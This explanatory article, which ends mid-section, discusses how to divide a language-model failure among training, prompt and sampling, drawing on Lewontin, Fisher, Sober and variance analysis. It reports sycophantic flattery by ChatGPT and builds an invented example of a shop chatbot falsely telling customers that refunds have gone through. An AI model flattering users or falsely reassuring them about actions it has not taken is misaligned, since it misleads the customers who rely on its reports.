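# Dividing an AI Failure Among Training, Prompt and Sampling When These Causes Interact

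## What it means to divide a failure among training, prompt and sampling

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Chatbots, coding tools and agents that act on a user's behalf are built on these models, and they sometimes state falsehoods or take actions that nobody asked for. Investigators usually find three causes of such a failure: how the developer trained the model, what the prompt said, and sampling, in which software picks each piece of text partly at random. Dividing the failure means giving each cause a share of it, as an accident investigator might attribute a crash mostly to worn brakes and partly to rain.

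A failure is easy to divide among its causes when each does separate harm, but causes often do harm together. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI tentatively traced ChatGPT's sudden flattery of its users to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. If several causes are harmless alone but harmful together, it is unclear what one cause's share of the harm would mean.

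### How an output comes about

Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers that set how strongly each of its simple processing units acts on the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, developers first run the model through billions or trillions of examples (pre-training) and then refine it for its intended uses (post-training). Post-training includes fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so a mistake in training is present in every later conversation, though it may show in only a few.

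The prompt is the text that the model receives. In a commercial product, it usually consists of a system prompt, which the company running the product writes once for all conversations, and the user's message. A prompt changes the model's input but not its weights. The company that writes the system prompt is often not the company that trained the model, which is one reason people argue about each cause's share of a failure.

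*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps. The network takes the prompt and any text it has produced so far, and computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in its vocabulary. A separate routine, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end.

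The usual way to adjust the sampler is through a number called the temperature. If the network gives token *i* a raw score ℓᵢ, then at temperature τ the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point, and that at temperature 1 the good one has a probability of 90% and the bad one 10%, or odds of 9 to 1. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of the odds, making them 3 to 1, so the bad token comes up a quarter of the time. Lowering it to 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, so the bad token comes up about once in 80 draws. Temperature here only raises or lowers a chance of error that the weights and the prompt have already produced, which is a mechanical reason to expect its effect to depend on theirs.

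"Sampling" can refer to a setting or a draw. The sampling setting, such as the temperature, determines how the sampler chooses tokens and stays the same from run to run. The sampling draw is the particular random choice of tokens in one run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this distinction in its statistics by treating temperature as a fixed condition and repetition of a run as a random one. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of the random draw but doesn't correct for a badly chosen temperature.

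*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) distinguishes the effect of the sampling setting from the effect of the random draw. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models at four temperatures, using five random seeds at each. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a new seed means a new draw. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, got different labels on different seeds for 23.6% of the requests, even with the same weights, request and setting. At temperature 0, the figure was 5.1%, so the draw mattered more at the higher temperature. Across the four models, full compliance was least common at the highest temperature, at 3.0%, perhaps because the text became less coherent.

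That 5.1% is surprising because the sampler always takes the most probable token at temperature 0, which should leave no randomness. Larsen attributes it to rounding in the chips' arithmetic and inconsistency in the judge. Willison (2025), quoting the company Thinking Machines Lab, also points to batching. Servers process requests in batches, and the results shift slightly with batch size, which varies with traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that removes the variation from batching. The software also accepts a seed with each request, so an operator can repeat a draw even when the temperature is above zero.

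Sometimes the company that runs a product cannot change the temperature, because the model's developer controls that setting as well as the training. For example, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, tells its customers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature they send.

### A constructed example

The following numbers are invented and serve only to try out ways of dividing a failure on a case where everything is known.

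A shop's chatbot sometimes tells a customer that a refund has gone through when it has not. Each such answer is a failure, and the failure rate is the fraction of runs under fixed conditions that end in one. The shop replays the same complaint many times under different conditions. Three of these conditions are *factors*, meaning that they could have been different and so could each be given a share of the failure. T is a flawed fine-tuning run, which rewarded reassuring answers. P is a provoking system prompt, which tells the model never to let a customer leave unhappy. S is a high sampling temperature.

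| Factors present | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| T | 4 |
| P | 2 |
| S | 0 |
| T and P | 30 |
| T and S | 8 |
| P and S | 4 |
| T, P and S | 60 |

"None" means that each factor is at its baseline, the state that takes its place when it is absent, because a chatbot with no training, prompt or sampling would produce no output. Here the baselines are the model before the flawed training run, a neutral system prompt and a low temperature. Different baselines would give different numbers. Epidemiologists also need baselines. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines the effect of a risk factor as the difference between the actual disease risk and the risk with that factor set to a chosen baseline value.

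The flawed fine-tuning run adds 4 points to the failure rate on its own. When the provoking prompt is also present, it raises the rate from 2% to 30%, an increase of 28 points, and when both other factors are present, it raises the rate from 4% to 60%, an increase of 56 points. The factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the state of another. If the effects of the fine-tuning run and the prompt simply added up, the two together would give a failure rate of 4 + 2 = 6%. They give 30%, so 24 points come from the combination.

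Suppose the shop wants to divide the 60 points. One engineer might start with the failing system and remove one factor at a time, while another might start with the clean system and add one factor at a time. Both are ordinary ways to test software.

| Factor | Fall on removing it from the failing system | Rise on adding it to the clean system |
|---|---|---|
| T | 60 − 4 = 56 | 4 |
| P | 60 − 8 = 52 | 2 |
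| S | 60 − 30 = 30 | 0 |
| Sum | 138 | 6 |

The total to be divided is 60 points, but the factors' shares add up to 138 by removal and 6 by addition. Neither engineer has made an arithmetic mistake. Removal counts some failures more than once, because a failure that needs all three factors disappears whichever one the engineer takes away. Addition misses every failure that needs more than one factor. The high temperature accounts for half of the failures by removal and none by addition.

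Dividing a failure rate is simple when the factors don't interact. Suppose T alone gives a rate of 30%, P alone 20% and S alone 10%, and the rates add, so that T and P give 50%, T and S 40%, P and S 30%, and all three 60%. Adding or removing a factor then changes the rate by the same amount, which is 30 points for T, 20 for P and 10 for S. These amounts sum to 60, so we can assign each factor its share of the rate without a theory.

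Medical researchers have long known that the percentages of a disease attributed to its different causes can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among people who only smoke, 3 among people who only drink and 12 among people who do both. If the people in the last group had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. Rothman and Greenland see no paradox in this, because smoking and drinking cause some of the cases together, and they add that the sum of such percentages has no upper limit. A health service can use the percentages to work out what it would gain by removing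 either cause, but not to divide the cases into separate shares.

Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, count individual cases in a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, all exposed to both smoking and asbestos. Of these, 35 get lung cancer: 1 would have got it without either exposure, 9 get it because of smoking alone, 4 because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because of the two together. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25, for a total of 55. (Their manuscript gives the fraction preventable by removing asbestos as 61%, but 25 out of 35 is 71%.) The total is 20 more than the number of cases because it counts the 21 joint cases twice and leaves out the one case that neither measure prevents.

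### One failure or the failure rate

"Why did the chatbot fail?" can mean why this conversation ended with a false promise of a refund, or why 60 conversations in 100 do. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that these are different problems that call for different tools. Their example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the general claim for the highest dose, but it found the specific claim unproven in the two test cases.

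The sampling draw can decide whether a single run fails, but it has no share in the failure rate, because a rate is an average over draws. In the last row of the constructed table, every run has the flawed training, the provoking prompt and the high temperature, and 60 runs in 100 fail. Only the draw separates those runs from the 40 that don't fail. The sampling setting does help determine the rate, because lowering the temperature halves it.

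The two questions also call for different evidence. One output reveals very little about a rate, so Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 100 outputs from every pairing of 12 models with 10 prompts for *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They warn that an investigator with only one output from each pairing could easily mistake random variation between outputs for an effect of the prompt or the model.

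More runs are not enough to divide a single failure among its causes, and explaining why requires three definitions. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), so the two interact, since gas has no effect unless someone presses the igniter. How well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the other equations alone, as when someone fixes the flame at low regardless of the knob's position. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, if a piece of meat came out well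 done, a counterfactual is that it would have been rare if the flame had been low.

With a language model, the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual is easy to miss. Running the chatbot again with a neutral system prompt is an intervention, and it uses a fresh random draw. The counterfactual question is what *this* run would have produced with a neutral prompt and the same draw. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues with a fresh draw, it thanks the user for asking. If the sampler reuses the original draw, the model continues by writing that purple is the colour of lavender.

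"The same draw" also needs a definition. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, write a language model as a structural causal model in which all the randomness sits in separate noise variables, so the values of those variables determine the text. They also point out that more than one set of equations produces the same probabilities, and that these sets can imply different counterfactuals. In the constructed table, 60 of 100 draws lead to failure with all three factors present, and 8 do with the prompt made neutral. Those 8 may be among the 60 on one sampler, so that 52 of the 60 failures needed the provoking prompt, and entirely different draws on another, so that all 60 needed it. Both samplers fit every number in the table. An investigator who knows how the actual sampler works and has saved its random state can determine which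 failures needed the prompt on that sampler. Otherwise some arbitrariness remains, which Dawid and Musio think extra information can generally reduce but not remove.

Even when rates are additive, a single failure may not divide the same way. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people and two exposures. Either exposure alone makes the first person ill, but only both together make the second ill. Each exposure alone therefore makes half the group ill, and both together make the whole group ill, so the rates are additive. The rates would be the same if one exposure harmed only the first person and the other harmed only the second. A method that divides the failure rate correctly may therefore still be wrong about a particular failed run.

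### Four positions

One position, which draws on the geneticist Richard Lewontin's argument about genes and environment, is that interacting causes have no shares. A second is that one can still divide the variation in failure rates across a range of conditions, and say what fraction of it goes with each factor and each interaction. Defenders of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divide the 60 points themselves by giving each factor its average contribution over every order in which one could add the factors. A fourth position is that shares need not sum to a whole, and that one should grade each factor in a single failure by what would have happened without it.

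## The argument that interacting causes have no shares

In 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin published the best-known argument against dividing an outcome among interacting causes. His paper appeared during a dispute over the psychologist Arthur Jensen's claim that IQ was about 80% heritable, meaning that about 80% of the variation in IQ across a population was associated with genetic differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, much of the later philosophical debate starts from Lewontin's paper.

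Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of the 1974 text, separates two tasks that people confuse. The first is to find out which of several possible causes was at work. For example, a doctor might ask whether a patient's disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many ordinary genes acting together with the patient's surroundings. If each patient belongs in one group or the other, counting the patients in each group divides the cases. The second task is to work out how much of a result each cause produced when several causes produced it together.

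The shop with the refund chatbot could face both tasks. Suppose 100 customers receive a false promise of a refund. In 30 of these cases the payment system had wrongly reported to the chatbot that the money had gone out, and in the other 70 the chatbot made the claim up. An engineer can fairly attribute 30% of the false promises to the payment system, but can't use that count to divide the other 70 among training, prompt and sampling, which all contributed to each of them. Lewontin blames the old quarrel over nature and nurture on confusing these two tasks. People tried to sort traits into genetic and environmental ones, when every trait needs both genes and an environment.

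### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin's main example is two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man lays bricks and his partner only prepares the mortar, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be an absurd way to work out how much each man contributed. Lewontin thinks it equally absurd to split a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his surroundings. When causes interact, he concludes, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

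If two bricklayers build a wall, each man's share can be found by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, every part of the wall needs both men. A chatbot's false promise is like the second wall. The score that the network gives each possible token is not the sum of one number for the weights and another for the prompt, because the prompt affects the score only through the weights. No words in the transcript came from training alone or from the prompt alone, so counting words cannot divide the failure between them.

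Lewontin's argument applies only where causes interact. In Pearce and Greenland's hypothetical group of smokers exposed to asbestos, it applies to the 21 people who would have stayed well if either exposure had been absent. Another 9 people got lung cancer because of smoking alone, and those cases can clearly be attributed to smoking.

### The norm of reaction

Lewontin wants scientists to measure the norm of reaction instead of shares. The norm of reaction is the full table of the outcome that each genotype produces in each environment. His example comes from older experiments on the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, in which biologists recorded how well the larvae of different strains survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few strains did badly at every temperature. Most did better at some temperatures than at others, and their survival curves cross, so a strain that survives better than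 another at one temperature may survive worse at a different one.

The eight failure rates in the constructed example are a norm of reaction too. The model takes the place of the genotype, and the prompt and temperature take the place of the environment:

| Failure rate (%) | Neutral prompt, low temperature | Provoking prompt, low temperature | Neutral prompt, high temperature | Provoking prompt, high temperature |
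|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the flawed run | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Model after the flawed run | 4 | 30 | 8 | 60 |
| Difference | 4 | 28 | 8 | 56 |

If the flawed run did not interact with the other factors, the bottom row would contain the same number four times, and the lines for the two models on a graph would be parallel. Lewontin accepts that in this special case a statistical division can describe how the causes work, but he warns against assuming that a real case is like it. Some scientists assume that effects add up because that is the simplest hypothesis, and he calls this a prejudice. Others defend the assumption as a first approximation, and he replies that it holds only near the conditions already studied. An engineer who added up the three factors' separate effects on the clean chatbot would predict a failure rate of 6%, a tenth of the true rate.

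With the full table, the shop can choose a repair without knowing any shares. Undoing the flawed run is the best single repair, because it lowers the rate from 60% to 4%. The table also shows that changing the prompt as well would lower the rate from 4% to 0.

Lewontin admits that nobody can measure the norm of reaction for a complex human trait, because nobody can raise the same genotype in several environments. Engineers can run the same weights under any prompt and temperature, but the number of combinations is an obstacle. Three factors that are each present or absent require 8 failure rates, while ten require 1,024, and each rate takes many runs to estimate.

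The rows also have to stand for something an engineer can identify. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples don't clearly separate the effects seen in different strains and places from the measurable factors behind them. The same confusion is easy with AI, since a team may learn that version 2 of a model fails more often than version 1 without learning which of the many changes between them is responsible.

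Lewontin also rejected the usual substitute for shares, which is to divide the variation across a population, because the result depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains. This part of his case has met more resistance. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, thinks Lewontin was wrong to call such estimates useless, since they are meaningful as descriptions of a particular population. Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, points out that if dependence on the population disqualified a causal claim, many accepted claims in other sciences would also fail. Even if Freese and Bourrat are right, dividing the variation in a population does not divide one person's height or one chatbot's false promise among its causes.

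### Hogben and Fisher

Another biologist, Lancelot Hogben, had made a similar argument four decades earlier, in a dispute with Ronald Fisher, the statistician who developed the analysis of variance. Tabery (2007), in *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate*, reconstructs the dispute, which began when Hogben wrote to Fisher in 1933. Hogben's figures for the number of eye facets in two strains of fruit fly imply that at 15 °C, low-bar flies averaged 189 facets and ultra-bar flies 52, and that at 25 °C the averages were 74 and 25. A low-bar fly raised at 15 °C therefore has, on average, 164 more facets than an ultra-bar fly raised at 25 °C. If we switch the strain first and then the temperature, heredity accounts for 137 of the 164 and temperature for 27. If we switch the temperature first, heredity accounts for 49 and temperature for 115. Hogben wrote that both figures for the environment were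 "equally entitled" to count as its contribution. Fisher replied that such cases would rarely matter in practice and that many of them disappear on a better scale, such as a logarithmic one for eye facets.

Fisher was nearly right about the flies, because a logarithmic scale turns equal ratios into equal differences and the flies' ratios are close. Low-bar flies have 3.6 times as many facets as ultra-bar flies in the cool and 3.0 times as many in the warm. The same scale would make temperature's effect uniform in part of the constructed table, because the high temperature doubles every failure rate above zero. But the clean chatbot's rate is zero, which has no logarithm. More importantly, the shop wanted to know how many of its 60 false promises to attribute to temperature, and knowing that temperature doubles the rate doesn't give that number. The doubling adds 2 points when only the provoking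 prompt is present and 30 when the flawed run is present as well.

### How much a cause contributed and how much difference it made

In "Of the Composition of Causes", a chapter of his *System of Logic*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill describes when the contributions of joint causes can be separated. He imagines one force driving a body north while another drives it east. The body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill calls this the composition of causes, in which the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. He contrasts it with chemistry, where hydrogen and oxygen combine into water and no trace of their properties remains.

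Mill adds that the water still weighs as much as the hydrogen and oxygen combined, so the same causes can add up for one effect but not for another. For example, the lengths of a system prompt and a user's message add up to the length of the chatbot's input, but their effects on the failure rate may not add up.

In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) refines the argument about shares with a case like Mill's, in which gravity and electricity together accelerate a particle. Suppose both forces pull the same way, with gravity supplying 3 metres per second squared and electricity 2. A physicist can calculate gravity's 3 from the masses involved without knowing anything about the charges, and that is how much gravity contributed. Without gravity, the acceleration would fall from 5 to 2, so gravity also made a difference of 3. The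 numbers match because the forces compose in Mill's sense, so we can usually ignore the distinction between how much a cause contributed and how much difference it made.

We cannot ignore the interaction between genes and diet when explaining a person's height. It makes sense to ask how much taller someone would have been with a better diet, but not how many centimetres of their height came from diet and how many from genes, because someone with no food or no genes would have no height at all.

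Sober thinks that interaction is only part of the trouble with height, because the effects of genes and diet can add up across a whole population and still leave no answer to how much each contributed. On this view, Mill's principle doesn't mark the boundary between causes with shares and causes without them. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, adapts an example of Sober's about corn plants, with three strains and three fertilisers. Each step up to a better strain adds 5 cm, whatever the fertiliser, and each step up to a better fertiliser adds 30 cm, whatever the strain. The worst combination produces a 75 cm plant and the best a 145 cm plant. We can divide the 70 cm difference into 10 cm for the strain and 60 cm for the fertiliser, but we can't divide the full 145 cm, because the 75 cm that even the worst plant reaches also needed both genes and an environment.

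The same limit applies to the simple version of the refund example, in which training, prompt and temperature added 30, 20 and 10 points without interacting. Those shares divide the rise above a baseline, not the chatbot's basic ability to write a false promise, which requires a trained model, an input and a sampler.

A physicist has a separate law for each force on the particle and can apply each law to the details of that one case. Nobody has a law for calculating a system prompt's component of a failure. Engineers instead learn how much difference a prompt made by running the model with and without it. Sober concludes that the sciences have no single way of apportioning causal responsibility.

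Northcott disagrees with that conclusion. He thinks one formula works in both physics and biology: the outcome with the cause present minus the outcome with a stated alternative in its place. If the alternative to a corn plant's genes is no genes, the genes account for its full height of 145 cm, and if the alternative to its environment is interstellar space, so does the environment. Northcott sees no paradox, because removing both would also reduce the height by 145 cm, not 290. His formula does give a number for each interacting cause, which Lewontin said was impossible, but in this example it credits both causes with the full height instead of dividing the height between them.

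### No division, or too many

Read literally, Lewontin's claim that interacting causes cannot have quantities is too strong. The 164 in Hogben's fly example divides exactly in two ways, as 137 plus 27 and as 49 plus 115. The 60 points in the constructed table also divide exactly, and in several ways. Suppose we add the factors to the clean chatbot one at a time and credit each with the rise that follows. If we add training, then the prompt, then temperature, their shares are 4, 26 and 30 points. In the opposite order, temperature gets 0, the prompt gets 4 and training gets 56, so even the ranking of the factors depends on the order. Over all possible orders, training's share runs from 4 to 56 points, the prompt's from 2 to 52 and temperature's from 0 to 30.

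The argument does establish that nothing in the failing chatbot makes one of these divisions more correct than the rest. All three factors are in place when a customer writes in, and the order in which an analyst adds them is a feature of the calculation. This holds even though the developer usually trains a model before a shop writes a prompt for it. If the shop had instead written its prompt first, for an older model, and then switched to the flawed one, the weights, prompt and temperature would be the same, and so would the 60% failure rate. If the shares differ between the two histories, the difference can't come from how the chatbot works.

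In a dispute over blame, the developer can truthfully say that its flawed run adds only 4 points to a clean system, and the shop can truthfully say that its prompt adds only 2. Each counts its own factor first, which assigns the joint effect to the other.

Lewontin also treats the matter as all or nothing, allowing quantities only if the causes are "utterly independent", but how much the argument undermines a division seems to depend on how strongly the causes interact. Suppose the flawed run alone gave a failure rate of 30%, the provoking prompt alone gave 20%, and the two together gave 52%. The run's share would be 30 or 32 points, depending on which cause was counted first, and for most purposes nobody would need to choose. The actual rates at low temperature are 4%, 2% and 30%, so the run's share is 4 or 28 points.

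### Choosing a rule for a purpose

The best reply to Lewontin is that people often divide things that have no natural parts. The man who mixes the mortar and the man who lays the bricks still have to share their pay. They might split it equally or by hours worked, and they can have good reasons to prefer one split, such as keeping both men willing to take the next job. We could divide a failure the same way, by deciding what the division is for and then looking for a rule that suits that purpose. For instance, we might require that the shares add up to the whole and that a factor that never changes the failure rate gets no share. The case for the Shapley value starts from a short list of such requirements.

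In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld asks whether courts could apportion legal responsibility for a harm by comparing its causes. He focuses on the several things people can mean when they say that one cause was more important than another.

A purpose can also determine which comparisons matter. Northcott describes a farmer who gets a yield of 4 units per plant and can afford one improvement. A new greenhouse would raise the yield to 6 and a new strain would raise it to 8, so she should buy the strain. Together they would lower the yield to 2, but she can't afford both, so this interaction doesn't affect her choice. A farmer who could afford both would have to take it into account, even though the facts about the plants and greenhouses are the same.

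Someone who sides with Lewontin can accept all of this and still deny that the resulting shares describe the causes. Two building crews might put up identical walls in identical ways, but one splits its pay equally and the other splits it by the hour. Their mortar mixers then take home different amounts because of the crews' pay agreements, not because of any difference in the walls. In the same way, one auditor might assign 4 of the 60 points to training while another assigns 56, though both could agree on how often the chatbot fails under each of the eight combinations of the three factors. Replaying the complaint again would not show that either auditor was right, because they disagree about which convention to use.

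This answer seems correct as far as it goes, but once people have adopted a convention, the shares are not arbitrary. Longitude is measured from Greenwich by convention, and a navigator can still get a ship's longitude wrong. Similarly, when an auditor reports that training accounts for 56 of the 60 points, others can test that claim against the failure rates, as long as the auditor also says that training was added last.

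## Dividing the variation in failure rates

Many people who accept Lewontin's argument about a single outcome think it doesn't apply to variation across a population. According to Northcott, biologists generally think that nobody can divide one person's trait between genes and environment, but that either may account for more of the differences in that trait across many people. The shop can likewise ask why some versions of its chatbot fail more often than others, and how much of that variation goes with training, rather than how much of a 60% failure rate is due to training. It can answer this kind of question with Fisher's analysis of variance.

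### The analysis of variance, step by step

Each combination of the three factors makes one version of the chatbot, so there are eight versions. If the shop gives all eight equal weight, their average failure rate is 13.5%. To measure how widely the rates spread, we subtract 13.5 from each version's rate, square the differences, and average the squares. The result, called the variance, is 392.75. More than two thirds of it comes from the one version that has all three factors and fails 60% of the time.

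The four versions with the flawed fine-tuning run fail 25.5% of the time on average, and the four without it fail 1.5% of the time. If nothing else varied, half the versions would lie 12 points above the overall average and half 12 points below it, so the variance would be 12² = 144. That is 36.7% of the total variance of 392.75. This is training's *variance share*, the fraction of the variation in outcomes associated with that factor. The same calculation gives variances of 110.25 for the prompt and 20.25 for temperature.

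These three amounts add up to 274.5, and the other 118.25 comes from interactions. If the effects of training and the prompt added up, versions with both would fail 13.5 + 12 + 10.5 = 36% of the time, averaged over the two temperatures, but they actually fail 45% of the time. Versions with neither would have an impossible failure rate of −9%, but their actual rate is 0. The additive prediction is wrong by 9 percentage points for every combination of these two factors, so their interaction has a variance of 9² = 81.

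| Source of variation | Variance | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T | 144 | 36.7 |
| P | 110.25 | 28.1 |
| S | 20.25 | 5.2 |
| T and P together | 81 | 20.6 |
| T and S together | 16 | 4.1 |
| P and S together | 12.25 | 3.1 |
| All three together | 9 | 2.3 |
| Total | 392.75 | 100 |

Removing factors one at a time gave shares that added up to far more than the whole, and adding them gave shares that depended on the order. The analysis of variance avoids both problems here by giving the interactions their own share, 30.1%, instead of assigning them to individual factors. Its shares add up to 100% (apart from rounding) and don't depend on an order.

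Training's 36.7% share of the variance reflects its average effect across all versions, not its effect alone. The flawed run adds only 4 points on its own, and its average effect of 24 points comes mostly from versions that also have the provoking prompt. Suppose a different chatbot failed 60% of the time when all three factors were present and never otherwise. No single factor or pair of factors would cause any failures, but the analysis would still attribute a seventh of the variance to each factor, 43% in total, and only 57% to interactions.

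### First-order and total indices

Engineers use the same arithmetic to find out which inputs matter most in a complicated computer simulation. They call the results Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. If Y is the failure rate and Xᵢ is the state of factor i, the first-order index is

$$\text{First}_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

We calculate it by averaging the failure rate for each state of the factor and dividing the variance of those averages by the total variance. This gives the same 36.7%, 28.1% and 5.2% as before.

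The total index also includes every interaction in which the factor takes part:

$$\text{Total}_i = \frac{E\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

Here X₋ᵢ means the states of all the other factors. We hold those fixed, measure how much the failure rate varies as factor i changes, and average the result over all their settings. The flawed run adds 4, 28, 8 or 56 points, depending on the prompt and temperature. Halving and squaring each number gives variances of 4, 196, 16 and 784, which average 250. Training's total index is 250 ÷ 392.75, or 63.7%. The prompt's is 54.1% and temperature's is 14.6%.

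The total indices add up to 132%, because each two-way interaction counts twice and the three-way interaction counts three times. They are useful for finding factors that act mainly by interacting with others. Temperature's total index is almost three times its first-order index, so an engineer who looked only at the first-order figure would underestimate its effect. Applied to variance, the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its factors, which would bring the sum back to 100%. All these figures assume that the factors vary independently.

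### Failure rates and single runs

So far, each version has been represented only by its failure rate. The shop could instead record every run as a pass or a failure, with equally many runs from each version. Overall, 13.5% of the runs fail, so the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome is 0.135 × 0.865 = 0.1168. Differences among the versions account for 0.0393 of this, or 34%, which is the earlier 392.75 expressed in fractions instead of percentages. The other 66% is variation among runs of the same version, where only the sampling draw differs.

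Training's share falls from 36.7% to 12.3%, although no failure rate has changed. If the shop grouped its runs in hundreds and recorded each group's failure rate, the draw's share would fall to about 2%. The draw's share therefore depends on how many runs go into each outcome. The clean chatbot never fails on any draw. The draw matters only because the other factors have already made failure possible, so its 66% share does not mean that chance produced two thirds of the failures.

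### A different set of chatbots

Lewontin objected that variance shares depend on the population studied. Suppose the shop has deployed only models from the flawed run, so that only four of the eight versions exist.

| | All eight versions | Only versions with the flawed run |
|---|---|---|
| T's share (%) | 36.7 | 0 |
| P's share (%) | 28.1 | 76.9 |
| S's share (%) | 5.2 | 14.6 |
| Interactions (%) | 30.1 | 8.5 |
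| Total variance | 392.75 | 494.75 |

Training's share is now zero, because a factor that is the same everywhere can't explain any differences. Yet undoing the flawed training run would still lower the worst chatbot's failure rate from 60% to 4%. A company that builds all its products on one model will always find that training's share is zero if it compares only those products. If nine in ten models had the flaw, training's share would still be only about 10%.

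The total variance has also increased, even though there is one fewer source of variation. The versions without the flawed run all have failure rates between 0 and 4%, while the remaining versions have rates from 4% to 60%.

An example in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) makes the dependence on population seem less strange. A fire needs a struck match and oxygen equally, but we usually say that the match caused the fire, because rooms almost always contain oxygen and people seldom strike matches in them.

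### Variance shares in studies of language models

Haase and colleagues divided the variation in creative answers rather than in failures. Their prompts asked for uses for a plastic bottle, and software scored the answers for originality from 1 to 5. The choice of model accounted for 40.9% of the variance in originality, the prompt for 36.4%, their interaction for 12.1% and repeated sampling for 10.6%. The researchers also counted the ideas in each answer. For that count, the model accounted for 51.3% of the variance, repeated sampling for 33.7% and the prompt for 4.2%. Both analyses used the same models and prompts, so the prompt's share depends on which outcome is measured.

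Besides training, the "model" factor includes each provider's default temperature, any built-in system prompt and the servers, so its 40.9% share includes part of the effect of the sampling setting. The share for repeated sampling may also include the effects of changes in server load.

The prompt's share of the variation also depended on which prompts were tested. Four of the ten were slight variations on the basic request, such as one with typing errors, and produced about the same originality. Much of the prompt's share came from instructions that pushed for unusual ideas, so a study with only the slight variations would probably have found a much smaller share. Telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet tripled the variance between models, from 0.037 under the basic request to 0.112. Grok 4.1 ranked first with this prompt and as low as eleventh with others, while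 Gemini 3 Pro always ranked first or second.

A single faulty prompt can change the result even more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, three models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across four wordings of the instructions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score (6.1% on a log-odds scale). A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. If these count as wrong, the prompt's share rises to 70%. The main analysis excludes the fifth wording, which makes sense for measuring what the models know. Someone investigating failures would want to include it, since a badly written prompt is one of the causes they are looking for.

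The same paper shows that the method of counting failures can also add variation. Three AI judges rated 141 answers from four models as safe or unsafe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own but 12.4% in interaction with the choice of judge. Rewording the instructions thus shifted the judges' ratings in different directions, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. If a shop uses an AI judge to count false promises, some of the variation it attributes to training or prompts may come from the judge.

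In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) come closer to dividing a failure, because they analyse errors. They used three kinds of prompt to ask 16 models to rate several aspects of the teaching in transcripts of mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds. They then compared each rating with an estimate of how much the teacher had added to pupils' learning that year. They put the two on a common scale and defined the error as the squared difference between them.

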